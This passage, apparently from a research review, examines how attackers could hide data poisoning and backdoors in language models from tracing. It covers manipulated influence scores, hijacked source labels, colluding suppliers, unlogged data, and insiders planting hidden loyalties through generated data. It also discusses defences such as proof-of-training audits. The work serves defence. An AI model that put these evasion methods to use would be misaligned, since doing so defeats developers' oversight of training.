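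A backdoor could be much harder to suppress than ordinary toxicity. If the trusted label lowered the log-odds of bad behaviour by 2 regardless of the rest of the prompt, a 5% rate of toxic text would fall to 0.7%, but a backdoor that works 98% of the time would still work 87% of the time. The label might have a stronger effect if the model had learned to link the backdoor to the untrusted source, but training does little to encourage that link when the trigger phrase alone predicts the payload. The developer could strengthen the link by adding documents with the trusted label that contain the trigger and continue normally. That would require knowing the trigger, and a developer who knew it could find the planted files with a text search.

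## How attackers could hide from tracing or mislead it

In most of the tests described so far, the attacker planted the poison but did not try to prevent tracing. A real attacker could also tamper with the scores used to rank training documents, the documents' source labels, the reports that start an investigation, or the record of what went into training.

### Inflating a score

Most research on manipulating attribution scores is about doing so for financial gain. If an AI developer pays suppliers according to how much their data influenced the model, a supplier can earn more by making its data look influential. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) tests a scheme that pays for the 100 highest-scoring training examples for each output. The dishonest supplier in the test makes small changes to real examples so that they are unusual for the model, since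 unusual examples tend to get high influence scores.

A supplier who knew what kind of data the developer used and how it trained the model could at least double its share of the payments. A supplier who could only query an earlier version of the model raised its share to between 1.85 and 6.43 times the original. Random changes of the same size had much less effect. Most of the tests used image classifiers, but the query-based attack also worked on a small text model trained on Shakespeare, where it raised the share from 0.35% to 0.92%.

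A model's trainer can change influence scores without changing the training data. In *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024) altered classifiers so that a chosen training image received the highest influence score. They succeeded with 64% to 88% of the images they tried, depending on the dataset, and accuracy fell by at most three percentage points. In another experiment, they multiplied all of a classifier's weights by a constant, which changes the influence scores but none of the predicted classes, so tracing can point to different data for two models that make the same predictions.

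These models were simple linear classifiers, and the researchers leave large models to future work. They also prove that some datasets contain examples that no such classifier would rank near the top. As one defence, they suggest checking that the model is at a minimum of its training loss, but language models usually aren't, even when the trainer is honest.

*Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi, 2025) studies a score that measures how much more often a model labels an example correctly when its training data includes that example. On one type of image classifier, altering ten images raised their average score by 0.43 to 0.62, depending on the dataset. Altering 1,000 images raised it by only 0.09 to 0.20, perhaps because the model can learn to label one altered image from others altered in the same way. The altered images look unnatural, so a careful person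 might reject them, but the researchers note that nobody can inspect a very large dataset by eye.

All these attackers wanted higher scores, whereas someone hiding poison wants lower ones. The results are therefore better evidence that an attacker could cast suspicion on clean data than that one could hide poison. To bury the poison under harmless decoys, a poisoner would have to fill most of the list of top-scoring examples with them. In the most successful of Wang and colleagues' tests, the supplier's 100 altered images went from holding about one of the top 100 places to holding about six. Decoys on that scale would waste some of an investigator's time but leave most of the list unchanged. A dishonest trainer is a greater danger, because the trainer could put an innocent supplier's file at the top.

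Someone can also mislead an investigation without altering anything. Influence methods often disagree about the same documents, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that people acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. Investigators can guard against this by choosing the method and the query before they see any results.

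### Making poison look uninfluential

Hammoudeh and Lowd provide the most direct evidence on hiding. They tested their renormalized influence scores against an attacker who knew the method and designed poisoned images to change a prediction while keeping their estimated influence low. This reduced the method's AUPRC for finding the poison only from 0.73 to 0.68. The AUPRC fell by about 0.1 for two of the four pairs of image classes and hardly changed for the other two.

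In a simpler test, the attacker used a fixed trigger but put it only on the images that looked least influential on a stand-in model. The table shows the resulting AUPRC.

| Tracing method | Images chosen at random | Images chosen with a clean stand-in | Images chosen with a backdoored stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renormalized influence | 0.997 | 0.925 | 0.940 |
| TracInCP | 0.613 | 0.356 | 0.772 |

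Renormalized influence still worked well, even though the attacker had the unrealistic advantage of knowing the target model's random starting weights. TracInCP, the version of TracIn that uses saved copies of the model, had a much larger drop in performance when the attacker used a clean stand-in model. But it improved when the stand-in had a backdoor, so an attacker couldn't reliably evade it this way.

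These results are encouraging for defenders, but Hammoudeh and Lowd tested their own method, and only on image classifiers. They left out their text attack because an attacker who can only replace words has less freedom. Someone attacking a language model may not need to design low-scoring poison anyway, since each document can already get a tiny score when 250 of them teach the same thing.

Other defences have had less testing of this kind. *SAGE* (2026) describes a method that finds poison by its similarity to examples already confirmed as poisoned. An attacker could try to evade this by making the poisoned examples more varied, which the paper leaves to future work to test. *TraceGuard* (2026) notes that attackers have repeatedly shrunk the differences that data filters rely on without weakening the attack. Attackers can also use influence scores to design poison, although according to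 *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, one such method has reliably changed behaviour only in image models.

### Borrowing a trusted source's name

A source label is useful only if it leads to whoever wrote the text. An attacker who buys an expired domain also takes over its label, and one who times a Wikipedia edit well can get poisoned text into the official snapshot under Wikipedia's name. A model trained to name its sources could then give the right label for a payload and still direct suspicion at an uninvolved organisation. If the label covers millions of pages, the investigator also still has to search them for the payload.

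A hijacked source would cause particular trouble for a developer who always prompts the model with a trusted label to suppress poisoned behavior. If the attacker had planted the poisoned data under that label, the prompt might trigger the behavior instead.

An attacker might also forge a label by writing another site's name into a page in the developer's label format. This should fail if the developer takes each label from the address its crawler visited and removes anything resembling a label from the text. Forgery is more likely to succeed in data from a contractor or vendor, because the developer may have to rely on the supplier to say where each document came from. Khalifa, Huang and their colleagues included no forged or hijacked labels in their tests of source-naming models, so their results don't show how often such labels would cause a model to name the wrong source.

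More detailed labels would help with hijacked domains. If a label included the download date, for example, an investigator could separate pages downloaded before a domain changed hands from those downloaded after. But each label would then cover fewer documents and be harder for the model to learn. A developer could avoid this by keeping the dates and account names in its own records and giving the model only the simpler label.

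### Reports that accuse clean data

Suppose someone wants a code assistant's developer to delete a rival's software library from the training data. That person could write an insecure function that uses the library and report it as the assistant's output. CodeTracer never runs the model, so it would search the training data for the flaw anyway and could return files from the rival's project.

The developer could catch a fabricated report by running the reported prompt several times and checking whether the assistant writes anything similar to the reported output. A more careful attacker might ask the assistant for insecure code and then leave that request out of the report. The developer would need its own log of the conversation to notice the omission.

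Hammoudeh and Lowd measured the damage an attacker could do by tricking their system into deleting clean training data. The system flags a suspicious prediction, then deletes the training examples that most influenced it until the prediction changes. In this test, the attacker's poison made the classifier unusually confident about a correct answer. When the system wrongly flagged that answer as the target of an attack, it kept deleting data until the answer became wrong. It removed 28% to 51% of the clean data, and accuracy fell by 6 to 21 percentage points. The system made this mistake only 5% to 20% of the time, depending on the trigger, but an attacker could try repeatedly.

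They suggest that a person should confirm that the prediction is wrong before the system deletes anything, or that the system should stop for review after deleting a certain amount. They tested neither remedy. Human review should work well for their images, since anyone can tell a car from a dog. It would be less reliable for insecure code, which programmers often miss, as Yan and colleagues found.

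An attacker who exploits a backdoor directly also chooses the prompt that investigators will later use to search for the source, and can disguise it. Disguised questions made sources harder to find in the *DataDignity* experiments. When Li and colleagues replaced key words in the question, their success rate at finding the source fell from 78% to 24% for the small model TinyLlama, but only from 77% to 57% for Llama-3.2-3B.

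### Spreading poison over many contributors

Grouping documents by contributor is a natural answer to redundant poison, because deleting everything from one contributor removes all of that contributor's poisoned documents at once. An attacker can get around this grouping by using several accounts.

In the earlier example, 250 identical documents gave the payload a probability of 0.984. The next table shows how much that probability falls if several suppliers contribute equal shares of the poison and the developer removes one supplier's data and retrains.

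| Suppliers sharing the 250 documents | Poisoned documents removed with one supplier | Fall in payload probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 0.484 |
| 2 | 125 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 25 | 0.0014 |
| 250 | 1 | 0.00005 |

Two colluding suppliers can hide nearly all of the effect from a test that removes one supplier at a time. Removing suppliers in pairs would catch those two, but 1,000 suppliers form 499,500 pairs. It makes more sense to group documents by their content or gradients and then check who supplied them. But this only works if the poison forms a recognisable group, and the poisoned code in the CodeTracer tests was too similar to clean code for Poison Forensics to separate.

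Most research on tracing poisoned data to its contributors concerns collaborative training, where several organisations train one model without sharing their data. *UTrace* (2024) lists handling coordinated attackers among the requirements for a practical tool. It puts a low false positive rate first, because a false accusation could have legal consequences for an innocent data owner. Jia and colleagues adapted two existing tracing methods, including Hammoudeh and Lowd's, to collaborative training and found that both did less well there. Both also did less well in ordinary training when the data was unbalanced. Gao and colleagues point out in the CodeTracer paper that methods for tracing malicious participants usually assume that someone stored gradient information during training.

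An attacker can also manipulate a contributor's total score. In *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026) simulated ten participants who jointly train an image classifier. The scores measured how much each participant improved the classifier. The attacker started in last place and rose to between second and seventh by adding artificial training images, with the final rank depending on the dataset and network. The honest participants' shares also changed, although they had done nothing differently.

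The researchers describe the attack as harmless to the classifier, but accuracy fell by as much as about four percentage points in some cases and rose by as much as about seven in others. A standard filter for unusual updates identified the attacker at most 2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Gao, Hui and colleagues also adapted the two attacks by Wang and colleagues to this setting. Those attacks produced smaller and less consistent gains in credit, so an attack on one attribution system may not carry over to another. The researchers' own attack raised the credit a participant received for improving the model, but they did not test whether a participant could escape blame for a particular bad output.

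### Documents missing from the log

A tracing method can rank only the documents it is given. If an employee or intruder adds poisoned data without recording it, no influence method, text search or source label will lead to the missing document, and the top-ranked document will be one that wasn't poisoned.

To check whether the log is incomplete, the developer can train a new model on everything in it. If the new model doesn't have the backdoor, something outside the log probably caused it. But this takes a whole training run and doesn't identify the missing data.

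Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note, discusses what developers would have to record to prevent the most serious attacks. It focuses mainly on secret loyalties, hidden goals such as advancing one person's interests, which a future AI system might pass on to its successors. Under Plan A, a company audits its finished models, prevents anyone from swapping a widely used model for another, and keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data. Under Plan B, it does the first two but doesn't track the data.

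Forethought expects Plan B to be insufficient eventually. With complete records, a company can filter the data before training and search it again if an audit finds something suspicious. Without them, it has to find a hidden behaviour by examining the model alone, perhaps without knowing the trigger. Forethought still recommends putting slightly more research effort into Plan B, because companies are more likely to lack complete records if superhuman AI arrives within a few years.

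The note's author suspects that leading companies do even less, auditing their models but not reliably preventing attackers from swapping them. An attacker who can replace the model doesn't need to poison the data, and tracing the replacement's behaviour through the original model's training data would produce only false leads. These are one author's judgments, and no experiment supports them yet.

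One common way to make a log tamper-evident is to store a digital fingerprint of each document and include the previous fingerprint in the next one. Changing an old entry would then alter every later fingerprint, which anyone with an earlier copy of the log could notice. However, this doesn't show that the log was complete to begin with.

### Checking the log against the weights

Proof-of-training methods test whether the recorded data produced the model. In earlier versions, the trainer saved copies of the model during training, and an auditor repeated parts of the run to check them. *Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) argues that this takes too much computation for language models and can miss the small weight changes that a backdoor requires. Its alternative, Proof-of-Training-Steps (PoTS), checks individual steps and repeats only part of each.

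After a training step, the trainer gives the auditor the new weights, the batch of data supposedly used and all the settings, including the random seeds. The auditor starts from the same old weights and repeats the step with that batch, but updates only the last layer or last few layers. The step passes if the two versions of those layers are nearly identical:

$$\lVert W_{\text{auditor}}-W_{\text{trainer}}\rVert_2<\varepsilon.$$

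The threshold $\varepsilon$ allows for small differences between honest runs. Leaving the other layers alone does no harm in a single step, because the gradients for the last layers depend only on the old weights. Over several steps, the other layers fall out of date, and the researchers found that detection became less reliable.

The check can be up to three times as fast as the training step, so checking every step would add at least a third to the training time if the two ran in turn on the same hardware. The auditor can save computation by checking only a random sample of steps. If the auditor checked 1% of steps and the attacker had hidden poison in 250 of them, the auditor would have about a 92% chance of checking at least one poisoned step.

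The auditor would still have to notice the poison in that step. Seddik and colleagues tested four models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters during fine-tuning. When a tenth of the batch was secretly poisoned, three of the models showed a clear difference in the last layer. The fourth, Llama-3.2-1B, showed a clear difference there only when half the batch was poisoned, although checking a few more layers made smaller amounts detectable. The method also detected when a trainer secretly ran one to three extra poisoned steps. The paper reports how far apart the weights were, but not a detection rate or a false positive rate, so it's hard to say how often an auditor would be right.

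A tenth of a batch is also a large share to poison. One poisoned document in a pretraining batch of 1,000 would make up only 0.1%, and nobody knows whether the resulting difference would stand out from ordinary variation. The method assumes that the trainer and auditor use identical hardware, and the researchers have not tested it on larger models or on pretraining.

PoTS also can't detect poison in the declared data. If the planted files are in the log, the auditor repeats the training step with the same files and gets the same weights. The auditor can use the proof to confirm that the log is complete, then use tracing to look for poison in it. Proof of training could also expose a trainer who altered the model to change its influence scores. Yadav and colleagues suggest cryptographic proofs for this purpose but did not test any.

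Outside access to the records would make tampering harder still. The public summary that the European Union's AI Act requires is not detailed enough to reveal a missing document. *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) proposes requiring large developers and data vendors to disclose their training datasets to an independent evaluator. An evaluator with its own copy could tell if a developer later changed the log. This check would still depend on the developer disclosing everything.

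### Text that another model wrote

Even a complete log may not lead back to the original source. Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote, and the log entry for such a document lists the model that wrote it. If that model had learned the payload from a poisoned web page, the page would not be in the new model's training data, so tracing could correctly identify the generated document without finding the attacker's page.

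How well an investigator can trace generated text to its original source depends on how the developer used the first model. If the model rewrote web pages one at a time, the developer can store each page's address with the new version. The investigator could then find the page from this log, even though a text search for the original wording would fail. If the model wrote freely, any of its training data could have contributed. The investigator would also have to trace the generated document through the first model, and errors would build up. A method that found the right source half the time would get both stages right only a quarter of the time, assuming the errors were independent.

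The second trace also requires the first model's training data, which another company may own and refuse to share. Hausenloy and colleagues add that developers can generate data privately, so it never passes through the vendors and publishers that a regulator might monitor.

An attacker inside the company could exploit this. Forethought suggests that someone with access to a half-trained model might use it to produce innocent-looking data that gives the finished model a hidden behaviour, perhaps with an improved form of subliminal learning. Reading the data wouldn't reveal the problem, and a log entry showing only that a model wrote it would be little help. Forethought recommends adding data generated partway through training only after someone has tracked and vetted its origin. To do that, a developer would need to record which version of the model wrote each document, what prompt it received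 and who ran it.
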